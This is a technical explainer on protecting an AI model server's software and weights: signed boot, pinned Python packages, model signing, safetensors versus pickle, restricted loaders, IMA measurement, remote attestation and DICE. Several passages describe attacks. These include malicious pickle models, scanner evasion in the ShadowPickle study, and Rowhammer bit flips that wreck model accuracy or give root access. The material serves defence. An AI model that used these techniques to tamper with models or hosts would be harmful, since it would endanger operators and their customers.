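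A read-only system image protects the rest of the operating system. Linux's dm-verity feature divides the image into small blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until one root hash remains. If the signed boot files include the root hash, the kernel can check each block as it reads it and return an error if the block has changed. The server still needs writable space for logs and downloads. Forbidding programs to run from that space gives only limited protection, because the approved copy of Python can still run a malicious script stored there.

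Python packages can go into the image when the operator builds it, and pip can check them at that point:

```
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The requirements file lists an exact version and a SHA-256 hash for every package, including dependencies. Pip stops if a download doesn't match its hash or if a dependency is missing from the list. The `--only-binary` option rejects packages in source form, which can run code while pip installs them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends hash checking even for the tool that verifies model signatures, since that tool is also a Python package.

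### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model takes as input. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, addressed this with a format that covers all the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

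The publisher's software hashes every file, and can split very large ones so that several processors share the work. It then writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The software puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same bytes, and signs it. The signature goes into a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged.

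Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key or, as LiteLLM now does, with a short-lived certificate. The Sigstore service issues such certificates to training jobs and developers and records each signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps a company notice if an insider releases a model in its name.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the checks an operator's software should make. The software first decides whether to accept the signer's identity, then verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. CoSAI recommends running these checks straight after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory. The second run can catch changes made while the files were on a shared disk, where they may have spent weeks. The disk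 should be read-only by then, or an intruder could change a file between the check and the load.

An operator who ignores files that the manifest doesn't list may load a Python file that an attacker added to the folder, even though every listed file matches. An operator who fetches the publisher's certificate from the same site as the model, as NVIDIA's instructions describe, has no protection on first use against someone who controls that site. It is safer to obtain the certificate once, verify it through a separate channel and keep it for later checks.

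Adoption of model signing is still patchy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle platform that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* offers the signing tool as a technology preview.

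Signing can completely eliminate the risk of a distributor altering a model, as CoSAI claims it does, only if people run the files that the publisher signed. Many people instead run quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory and often come from a third party. The third party can sign its copy, but the signature only proves who made the copy. To check that it is a faithful conversion, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

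In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether the quantised files in the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, could be reproduced. Of the 198 repositories that contained usable files, none recorded everything needed. Details of the build environment were most often missing, such as the compiler settings, which can change how numbers round. Liu and Tsai still reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary Intel-type processors after working out the missing settings for four repositories. For the example server, the simplest solution is to download the signed original, quantise it in-house and sign the result.

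### Formats that hold only numbers, and restricted loaders

A signature doesn't make a pickle file safe to open, so the file format matters too. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a short header with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. Unlike pickle, it has no instruction for calling a function. It also can't hold the model's program, so the operator needs to get that from a library they already trust.

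Pickle is still widely used. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports 1.3 million new pickle files over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 new safetensors files. Publishers who have switched formats sometimes leave a pickle copy in the repository, so operators should download only the files they intend to load.

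People who must open pickle files can use a restricted loader, which permits only certain functions. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has one called `weights_only`, on by default since version 2.6. Its fixed list leaves out functions that some legitimate models need. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off to avoid such rejections.

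PickleBall instead builds a separate list for each library by reading the library's source code. It starts from the definition of the model's class and follows every type of object that the class can contain. If a type has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns. Otherwise it permits creating objects of that type and examines their parts. At loading time, PickleBall replaces anything outside the list with an inert placeholder and raises an error if the program tries to use the placeholder. This lets a model load even when it contains unneeded objects, such as leftover training records.

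Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's loader and two scanners, which look for signs of malice without restricting what a file can do:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

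PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's loader comes entirely from four of the 16 libraries tested, where PyTorch's loader accepted no models. Most of PickleBall's failures were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which refer to the same code by inconsistent names. The researchers also had to edit some libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. Ohayon and colleagues object that making a list for every library is impractical, and propose a scanner trained on examples of malicious files. Their scanner beats PickleBall on F1, a score that combines missed attacks with false alarms. But on a server that holds customers' data, a missed attack is much worse than a model that won't load, so a restricted loader seems the better choice.

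Stopping all 84 malicious models shows only limited protection, because all of them worked by calling a forbidden function. An attacker might instead combine permitted functions to do harm, which Kellas and colleagues leave as an open question, or attack the loader itself. PyTorch's loader has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that a malicious model could run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only` switched on. PyTorch fixed this in 2.6.0, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes another flaw that lasted until 2.10.0. The loader failed to check some pickle instructions properly, so a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code.

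A safetensors reader can have bugs, like any file reader, but it has far fewer instructions to get wrong. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the operator can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access. A malicious pickle file might take over that machine and tamper with the weights, but the converted file can't carry the pickle file's code to the server.

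### Sealing

A signature check does not limit what malicious code can read once that code has passed the check. Sealing limits this by encrypting a secret so that the machine can decrypt it only in a specified measured state. The example server's disk holds customers' records and the private key that identifies the server to customers. The operator can encrypt the disk and seal the disk's encryption key.

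To unlock a disk only when the expected software has booted, the operator gives the TPM the disk key and a list of the boot measurements that certain platform configuration registers (PCRs) in the TPM must contain. The TPM returns an encrypted copy of the key that no other TPM can decrypt. At each start, the boot software passes this copy back, and the TPM decrypts it only if the registers match the list.

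Sealing could have limited the damage from the forgotten shims. An old shim has a valid signature, but its hash differs from that of the shim the operator approved, so the TPM would keep the disk locked. For this to work, the operator needs to include the register that records the boot programs. The register that records the secure boot settings and the certificates the firmware used is not enough on its own, because an old shim signed under the same certificate might leave it unchanged.

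Sealing does not protect files once the disk is unlocked, so a malicious Python package that runs an hour later can read them like any other program. Legitimate updates also change the measurements, so the operator must reseal the key to the expected new values before restarting, and keep a recovery key elsewhere in case those values are wrong. With many servers, it may be easier to have another machine hold the keys and release them remotely.

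### Pinning, patching and signs of failure

Pinning software to a fixed version keeps out malicious releases, but it also keeps out security fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, the versions packaged in two releases of that Linux distribution, as still vulnerable to the memory flaw fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0. An operator who had pinned either version would also still be vulnerable.

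A reasonable compromise is to wait about a week before adopting routine releases and to review urgent fixes at once. A week's wait would have avoided October's short-lived LiteLLM release. How urgent a fix is depends on the server. The PyTorch flaw can be exploited only if someone loads a malicious pickle file, so on a server that opens only approved safetensors files, there is time to test the new version first. A flaw that any customer can trigger over the network needs to be fixed immediately.

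Each check also has its own running cost, and some failures leave traces that an administrator can look for.

| Check | Main cost | Possible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Owners may be unable to return to an older version that worked better | A version that nobody approved, or an update missing from the administrators' records |
| Secure boot | Revocations can stop old boot loaders and recovery disks from starting | An unfamiliar boot file, an unexpected Machine Owner Key or an outdated dbx |
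| Signed drivers | The operator must sign each driver they compile | A kernel warning that it has loaded an unsigned driver |
| Read-only image | Every change needs a new image and usually a restart | System folders that accept changes |
| Pinned packages | Fixes wait for somebody to approve new hashes | An installed package that isn't in the requirements file |
| Signed models | Each conversion needs a new signature | A valid signature from an unexpected identity, or files missing from the manifest |
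| Restricted loading | Some legitimate models won't load | Code that sets `weights_only=False`, or a model that opens a network connection while loading |
| Sealing | Updates can lock the operator out | A disk that still unlocks after an unapproved change to the boot files |

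## How to detect that code or weights have changed

In measured boot, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The TPM can tie a disk key to approved boot software only because it receives these hashes. The resulting record can also reveal an old shim that secure boot accepted.

The record should cover some data as well as code, because an attacker who can switch on a debugging feature may not need to change any code. According to Trusted Firmware's *Measured Boot Design*, which describes an open-source boot firmware, this data includes debug settings, configuration that affects which firmware loads, and the counters that show whether firmware is up to date.

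### How a register accumulates measurements

The PCRs that record the boot start from a fixed value, usually zero, when the server powers on. After that, software can change a register only by asking the TPM to extend it:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. As a toy version of the rule, suppose the new value is the last three digits of 3 × old value + measurement, and the shim, GRUB 2 and the kernel have measurements 214, 507 and 389. Somebody then alters GRUB 2, which changes its measurement to 508.

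| Register after | Approved software | Altered GRUB 2 | GRUB 2 before the shim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First program | 214 | 214 | 507 |
| Second program | 149 | 150 | 735 |
| Kernel | 836 | 839 | 594 |

Each column ends in a different value. The last column contains only approved programs, but their order matters because a shim that runs after GRUB 2 can't have checked GRUB 2 first.

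The altered GRUB 2 can't prevent its own measurement, because the shim measures it before GRUB 2 runs. Once running, it can send the TPM any further measurements. With the toy rule, it could hide the change by sending a measurement of 319 when the register holds 839, which brings the register back to 836. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that leads back to the approved value. The attacker also can't clear the boot registers without restarting the machine, which makes the firmware measure everything again from the beginning.

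The same arithmetic works for a model if something measures it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) simulated a boot on a software imitation of a TPM and extended one register with a value standing in for a model's hash. Substituting a different value made the register stop matching its reference. The test used neither a real model file nor a hardware TPM, so it shows only that the scheme works in principle.

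### Replaying the event log

A wrong register value shows that something in the sequence changed, but not what. The firmware and operating system therefore keep an event log, which lists the measurements in order and describes each one. To replay the log, a checking program starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry and compares the result with the register's current value. Linux IMA's *Verifying IMA Measurements* demonstrates a small tool that does this for the boot registers. If the two match, the program can rely on the entries and look up each one in its list of reference values.

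The log sits in ordinary memory, where an intruder with enough privileges can edit it. But the TPM has already combined the original entries into the register, so replaying an edited log won't produce the register's value. Software therefore can't change a list anchored in a TPM without being detected, according to strongSwan's *Integrity Measurement Architecture*. The operator learns that somebody changed the log, though not necessarily which entry.

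The checker should run on a separate machine from the server it checks and receive the register values signed by the TPM. A malicious kernel could give false values to a checker running on the same server.

### From boot programs to files

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file before a program uses it, adds an entry to its own log and extends a register, usually PCR 10. The log's first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the file measurements to the boot that preceded them (*IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA documentation).

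Unlike the boot log, the IMA log keeps growing while the server runs, so IMA may add entries while the checker is collecting the log and the register. According to *IMA Event Log* in the IMA documentation, IMA writes each log entry before extending the register. The log may therefore end with entries that the register doesn't yet include, but it never lacks an entry that the register does include. The checker can stop replaying when its result equals the register and leave the remaining entries for the next check.

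A policy determines which files IMA measures. The built-in `tcb` policy covers executed programs, libraries mapped into memory as code, kernel modules, firmware, and any file that the administrator account, root, opens for reading. The Linux distribution openEuler also has a narrower policy, `exec_tcb`, which leaves out the files that root only reads, according to openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*.

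### Why measuring Python doesn't measure Python code

Suppose the example server starts its service with `python server.py`. The kernel executes the Python interpreter, so IMA measures the interpreter, along with any compiled libraries in the packages. But the kernel treats `server.py`, the packages' source files, `.pth` files and `sitecustomize.py` as data that the interpreter reads. Python also caches compiled copies of imported modules and usually runs those, so an attacker may change the cache and leave the source alone.

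If the service runs as root, `tcb` measures all of these files. But administrators normally run network services under an unprivileged account to limit the damage from a break-in, and `tcb` then does not measure the scripts. Startup files like those in the LiteLLM malware could run every time such a service started without adding an entry to the log.

The built-in policy also skips tmpfs, a memory-only file system that Linux often uses for temporary files, so IMA doesn't record scripts or ordinary programs run from tmpfs, even if root runs them.

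An operator can close most of this gap with a custom policy. According to Linux kernel documentation, a rule can select files by user, owner, file system or security label. The obvious rule would measure everything that the service's account reads, but that includes logs and customers' documents. IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* advises against measuring files that change often, because they have no approved hash to match and each change means more work for a slow TPM. It is better to put the interpreter, packages and scripts on their own read-only file system and measure every file that anyone reads from it:

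```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ fsuuid=<ID of the Python file system>
```

This may add thousands of entries, which is manageable. The IMA documentation estimates up to 300 bytes per entry and up to 100,000 entries over time, or about 30 megabytes.

A custom policy loaded at boot replaces the built-in one, so the operator has to copy over any built-in rules they still need. IMA follows the first rule that matches a file, so the rules for executed programs should come before the exception for tmpfs. The operator should test the policy first, since an empty or malformed policy file stops Linux from booting.

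The service could still run a script from outside the measured file system, such as from a download folder. To catch this, the interpreter has to check each script with the kernel. It can't do this by having the kernel execute the file because, as Openwall (2024) points out in a patch posting, `python script.sh` might then start a different interpreter, Bash. According to the kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*, developers solved this in Linux 6.14 with a flag called `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, which lets a program check whether the kernel would allow a file to run, without actually running it. The same set of changes connected IMA to these checks.

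The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes two settings that go with the flag. Under `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE`, interpreters should refuse scripts that fail the check. Under `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, they should refuse commands typed by a user or passed as arguments. Neither setting has any effect unless the interpreter implements it, so the operator needs a build of Python that applies the check to every code file it reads, including startup files and imported packages.

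### What it costs to hash the weights

The weights also need their own rule because the service reads them as data. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, which takes 70 seconds to hash on a processor core that handles 2 gigabytes per second. Publishers usually split large models into several files, and eight cores could hash eight equal files in about nine seconds if the disk could supply 16 gigabytes per second. Either delay is tolerable on a server that restarts once a month, but the 70-second delay is a nuisance for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

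Linux's fs-verity feature checks individual files with a hash tree, like the one dm-verity uses for the system image, instead of a single hash of the whole file. The weights fill about 34 million blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). Each block's hash takes 32 bytes, so the lowest layer of the tree occupies about 1.1 gigabytes. A block can hold 128 hashes, so hashing them in groups of 128 leaves about 267,000 hashes, then 2,087, then 17, and finally a single root hash. To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes that block and the four blocks of hashes between it and the root. It keeps verified hashes in memory, so most later checks need less work.

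A hash tree saves time when several servers each load only part of a model, because each server hashes only its own part. It saves no time on a server that loads the whole model, because the kernel still has to hash all 140 gigabytes. The tree also protects against later changes to the file, because the kernel checks each block as it reads it from the disk. With only a single hash at load, a program that rereads the file an hour later may get altered weights.

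Linux's IMA can use such a tree too. If a rule includes `digest_type=verity`, IMA records the file's fs-verity digest instead of an ordinary hash. The reference value must then also be an fs-verity digest, because a plain SHA-256 hash of the same file would not match.

Hashing a random sample of blocks takes much less work than hashing them all, but it is likely to miss a careful edit that changes only a few blocks. A 1% sample means hashing 1.4 gigabytes and has a 1% chance of finding a change confined to one block. If the attacker changed 300 blocks, the chance would be about 95%. Sampling might be useful between full checks for finding a failing disk or a wholesale replacement.

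### Changes after the check

A correct hash describes a file only as it was when the hash was computed. If a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, an attacker can substitute another file between the two steps. The kernel documentation recommends checking a file that is already open, so that the check and the read refer to the same file. A program can also read weights into memory once, hash that copy and load the same copy onto the GPU.

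If a process opens a file for reading while another process has it open for writing, IMA records an all-zero hash in its log, according to the IMA documentation. A legitimate program may have caused the overlap, but the checker cannot determine which content the first process read.

Weights on remote storage need more care because servers often mount cloud storage through FUSE, which lets an ordinary program supply the contents of a file system. That program can supply different data when IMA hashes a file than when the model loader reads it. The operator should therefore copy the weights to a local disk before measuring them.

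IMA also measures only files, so code can reach memory in other ways without leaving a log entry. An attacker might exploit a memory flaw in the service, or a malicious package might download text and pass it to Python's `exec` function. PCR 10 then doesn't change. Administrators can look for signs such as an unexpected network connection or process. They could also look for newly created code in memory, but on an AI server this would raise many false alarms, because PyTorch's compiler generates code while a model runs. Restarting the server clears injected code that exists only in memory, but it also destroys the evidence, so investigators should copy the memory first.

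### Bit flips in GPU memory

Weights in GPU memory can change without any program writing to them. The memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses the same rows rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker who can run a program on the GPU may be able to flip bits in the model's weights this way. The file on disk and the PCRs don't change, so every check described so far would pass.

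*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU, and its error correction was switched off. The researchers attacked five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, using four bit flips they had found in the GPU's memory. They tried each flip up to 50 times, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. This took about half an hour per model.

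Flipping a single bit was enough to ruin a model. With two of the four flips, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to below 0.1% in the worst attempt. The other four models did no better, and on average eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy. With the remaining two flips, no model lost as much as 0.1 percentage points.

The difference comes from how a computer stores a 16-bit number. Some bits form an exponent, which sets the number's size, and others form its digits. The harmless flips changed only the digits. The two destructive flips changed the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1, which multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, far larger than anything the model adds it to.

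The researchers didn't test language models, so the effect on the example server's model is uncertain. A collapse on this scale would at least be easy to detect if the operator regularly tested the model on a few questions with known answers. A flip that causes occasional errors would be much harder to find this way. *GPUHammer* mentions checksums over the weights as one proposed defence, and these could catch small changes if the server recomputed them from GPU memory.

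Later attacks went beyond the weights. ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) describes an attack that used bit flips to gain control of all GPU memory. In demonstrations, it reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0%. The attackers could do this by tampering with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, so a checksum over the weights might not have detected the change. They could also copy a language model's weights.

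The standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair errors. On the A6000, *GPUHammer* found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%, and ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory. ECC stopped the early attacks because they produced few bit flips, and the GPU can repair any single flip within a small group of bits.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is no longer enough on some GPUs. With ECC off, its attack produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. At these rates, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same 16-byte group. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and three can look like a single error, which leads ECC to "correct" the wrong bit.

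With ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four sections of the A6000's memory and found 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, plus one that corrupted data silently. They could cause about one detected error an hour, and each made the GPU unusable until a reset. They used both kinds of error to gain root access to the host. Detected errors could be used this way because a GPU program can keep using corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after a detected error. They didn't measure the effect on any model's accuracy, but an attacker with root access could replace the model.

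NVIDIA now recommends combining several defences, according to OSG (2026), an organisation that shares computing power among researchers. These include ECC, tighter control over who shares a GPU, and hardware limits on which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, which a component called the IOMMU enforces. NVIDIA says these memory limits can block or substantially reduce the route to root access. That seems somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues used their silent error to gain root access even with the IOMMU on, through an earlier attack that ThaiCERT traces to weaknesses in the GPU driver. Operators should therefore also keep the driver patched, though a new driver can't repair the memory itself.

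OSG also repeats NVIDIA's advice to monitor memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. A sudden rise in corrected errors may indicate an attack in progress. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it may record a silent error as an ordinary correction.

How much of this applies to the example server depends on its GPUs and on who can run programs on them. Lin and colleagues tested GPUs with HBM, the type of memory in most large data-centre GPUs, and newer GPUs with the same type of memory as the A6000. They found no flips on either, but other attack patterns might still work. Customers who can only send requests to the model can't run the necessary GPU program, but a malicious Python package could. If the operator rents out GPU time, assigning each GPU to one customer stops customers from flipping bits in each other's models. According to *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA's confidential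 computing mode does this, and its MIG feature has a similar effect by giving each user separate memory.

### Comparing files and scanning them

Hash checks compare a file with a known value, so they detect any change but require an approved original. An operator who downloads a pickle model from a stranger may not have one. A scanner looks for signs of malicious content instead, so it doesn't need an approved original, but it can only detect attacks it recognises.

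Most pickle scanners read the file's instructions without running them. Some flag any file that calls a function on a denylist of dangerous ones, while others flag any function that isn't on an allowlist. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains the weaknesses of both methods. Python has only a few basic functions for running commands, but so many library functions call them indirectly that no denylist includes them all. An allowlist raises false alarms because models legitimately use many functions and libraries keep adding more. Hugging Face's scanner uses both lists and leaves the user to judge functions that are on neither, which most users aren't equipped to do.

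Liu and colleagues then tested four scanners. They found 22 ways that five common machine-learning libraries can end up opening a pickle file, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. They also found 133 library functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these.

Dynamic scanners load the model in an isolated environment and monitor the system calls it makes. This is slower than static scanning, and malware may do nothing malicious if it detects the test environment.

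Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, compared these designs, along with PyTorch's restricted loader, on 3,000 benign models and 3,000 malicious ones that used three new attacks:

| Tool | Design | Malicious models caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Denylist | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | Restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
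| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 2,681 | 0 |

Across all five tools, 48.5% of the tests on malicious models missed the attack, rising to 63% for the most evasive of the three attacks. Fickling caught every attack but also flagged 94% of the benign models, so its warnings barely help distinguish malicious models from benign ones.

Pradhan and colleagues designed their attacks to evade these tools, so the rates show what a skilled attacker could achieve, not how much of the malware in circulation goes undetected. ModelTracer did better than ModelScan here, but in the PickleBall study's tests ModelScan stopped far more malicious models than ModelTracer, so an operator can't assume that a scanner will score the same on a different collection of malware.

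All the misses for PyTorch's loader came from the most evasive attack, which works only if the victim also installs a Python package from the attacker. An operator who installs only packages with approved hashes would block that step, so the risk to a well-run server is lower than the result suggests.

Malicious models have passed scanners outside the laboratory too. The security company ReversingLabs found two on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner hadn't flagged. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed the scanner, but anyone who had already downloaded them would still have had the files. Operators should record each model's hash with its scan result and rescan the stored copy when the scanner improves. If the new scan finds something, they can search their servers' event logs for the hash to learn which machines loaded the file.

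## How attestation proves a machine's state to someone else

An operator can hash files and replay logs on their own machines, but a customer of the example server can't do either. All the customer's evidence has to come from the server, which an intruder may already control. Attestation therefore has the TPM sign the evidence, so that the server's software can pass it on but can't alter it undetected.

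*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334.

| Role | On the example server | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The server, including its TPM | Signed evidence of its state |
| Endorser | The server's manufacturer | Certificates showing that the TPM's keys are genuine |
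| Reference value provider | The suppliers of the firmware and software, or the operator | The measurements that approved code should produce |
| Verifier | Software run by the customer or by a company they trust | A verdict on the evidence |
| Relying party | The customer's client program | The decision to send data or withhold it |

A verifier under the operator's control would be of little use to the customer, because the operator could make it approve anything.

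Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the customer, whose software forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server sends the evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to every customer. The passport model saves work when a server has thousands of customers. It also avoids giving every customer a list of the installed software, which would help an attacker look for known vulnerabilities. But a customer may receive a result that is hours old, so it needs an expiry time.

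### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the customer runs their own verifier and has already stored the manufacturer's root certificate. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe the exchange for routers and similar equipment, and it works in much the same way on a server:

1. The verifier generates a random number, or nonce, of up to 32 bytes. It sends the nonce to the server with a list of the PCRs it needs.
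2. A program on the server, the agent, passes the nonce to the TPM. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the register values, which produces a quote.
3. The agent sends back the quote, the event logs and the certificate for the key that signed the quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, then replays the logs.
5. The verifier compares the log entries with its reference values and applies its policy.
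6. The customer's client program sends its requests if the server passes and closes the connection if it fails.

The nonce prevents an intruder from replaying a quote saved before the break-in, because the saved quote contains an old nonce. When Sokolov tried such a replay on a software TPM, the verifier rejected the quote. A matching nonce shows only that the TPM signed the quote after the challenge. The measurements may date from a boot months earlier, and the server's state can change a moment after the TPM signs.

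Software can also use the nonce field to tie a quote to other data. Sokolov combined the nonce with a hash of the record an AI agent made of its action, and the verifier rejected a forged record that arrived with the genuine quote. This lets the verifier detect later changes to the record, but the agent's software could still have written a false record to begin with.

The TPM prevents forged quotes by restricting its attestation key to signing quotes it has produced itself. If a malicious operating system writes a false list of register values and submits it for signing, the TPM won't sign it with that key. Devices have a separate identity key for answering other challenges.

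The certificate chain lets the verifier reject a fake TPM. An attacker can write a program that imitates a TPM and signs any register values they like, but they can't get the manufacturer to certify the program's key. The verifier checks each signature from the attestation key's certificate up to the root certificate that the customer stored.

The verifier also needs to know which machine the TPM is in. Fedorkow and colleagues require the certificates for the attestation key and the identity key to contain the same serial number. This makes it harder for a compromised server to answer with a healthy machine's quote (a relay attack). Many TPMs come only with a certificate for their endorsement key, which shows that the chip is genuine but doesn't identify the computer around it. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, doesn't check a machine's identity by default, according to its documentation,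 *Attestation Security*. The operator has to match keys to machines, for instance with an inventory. Even then, a thief who moves the TPM into a counterfeit server may get that server accepted, so the data centre also needs physical security.

A customer who rents a virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, a program that the cloud provider runs. Keylime warns that no certification programme covers virtual TPMs, so the customer typically has only the provider's assurance that the virtual TPM works correctly.

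The verifier can detect an altered log by replaying it, because an edited log no longer produces the quoted values. If a register already holds a known good value, the verifier can skip that register's log.

### DICE for devices without a TPM

A network card usually has no TPM, but its firmware can produce evidence using the secrets that DICE derives for each boot layer.

The manufacturer fuses the first secret into the chip, where only a small engine, usually in read-only memory, can use it. The engine combines this secret with a measurement of the first code that runs after the engine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) calls the result the Compound Device Identifier.

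Suppose the card starts a loader and then its main firmware. As a toy rule, let each new secret be the last three digits of 7 × current secret + measurement. The device secret is 482, and the measurements of the loader and main firmware are 305 and 118:

loader's secret: 7 × 482 + 305 = 3,679, which gives 679

main firmware's secret: 7 × 679 + 118 = 4,871, which gives 871

Changing either layer by one changes the final secret:

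| Secret | Approved code | Altered main firmware (119) | Altered loader (306) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 482 | 482 | 482 |
| Loader | 679 | 679 | 680 |
| Main firmware | 871 | 872 | 878 |

For attestation, the device derives a key pair from each secret. The manufacturer certifies the loader's public key at the factory. At each start, the loader computes the main firmware's secret and signs a certificate containing the firmware's public key and measurement. It then erases its own secret and hands control to the main firmware. When a verifier sends a nonce, the main firmware signs it, and the verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer.

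If the main firmware has been altered, its certificate lists a measurement of 119, which doesn't match the reference value. An altered loader could put a false measurement in that certificate, but the loader's own key would then come from 680, and the manufacturer never certified that key.

Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains that every layer must erase its secret before transferring control. If the loader left 679 in memory, altered firmware could compute 871 and impersonate the approved version. With the toy rule, it could also work backwards from its own 872 to 679. Real devices prevent that backwards calculation by using a one-way function.

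DICE needs little more than read-only memory and a fused secret. *DICE Security Guide*, an online tutorial, describes it as suitable for GPUs, network cards, disks and BMCs, and a TPM as suitable for PCs and servers. Updating the loader on a DICE device changes its key, and someone has to certify the new one, whereas a TPM's endorsement key stays the same when firmware changes. A TPM can also accumulate measurements of thousands of files after boot, which makes it the better choice for the example server's main board.

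Some manufacturers can update the DICE engine itself. The compound identifier doesn't reflect those updates, according to the Trusted Computing Group, so customers have to trust the manufacturer.

If an update changes the secret used for sealing, the device could lose access to its own stored data. Linaro, an engineering company that works on Arm software, notes that Google's version of DICE derives two secrets per layer, one for attestation and one for sealing. The sealing secret can then stay the same through an approved update.

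### Reference manifests and legitimate updates

A reference integrity manifest (RIM) is a signed list of the measurements that a particular software release should produce. The software's supplier usually signs it. On the example server, the board's maker could sign one for the boot firmware, and the Linux distribution one for the kernel and system files. Nobody else is likely to have the operator's exact mix of Python packages and settings, so the operator has to sign the manifest for those. A customer who accepts it is trusting the operator's choice of software. The customer can at least compare the model weights with the publisher's signed hashes if the operator uses the original files.

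Boot programs run once and in a fixed order, so a firmware manifest can list a single final value for each register. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest also including the intermediate hashes, which help find the cause when the final value is wrong. After boot, programs start in an unpredictable order, so their manifest has to list each file, and the verifier calculates the expected register value from the log.

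A signed manifest can still contain bad values, because an insider at the supplier or an intruder in its build system could alter the software before the supplier measures it. If two sources give different values for the same file, the verifier's policy has to determine which one to trust. Suppliers also don't all use the same format. TCG has one, and the IETF's Concise Reference Integrity Manifest was still a draft in March 2026, according to *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

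Legitimate updates are a more common problem. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that a verifier comparing hashes can't distinguish an update from an attack. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that a machine will fail attestation after a kernel update.

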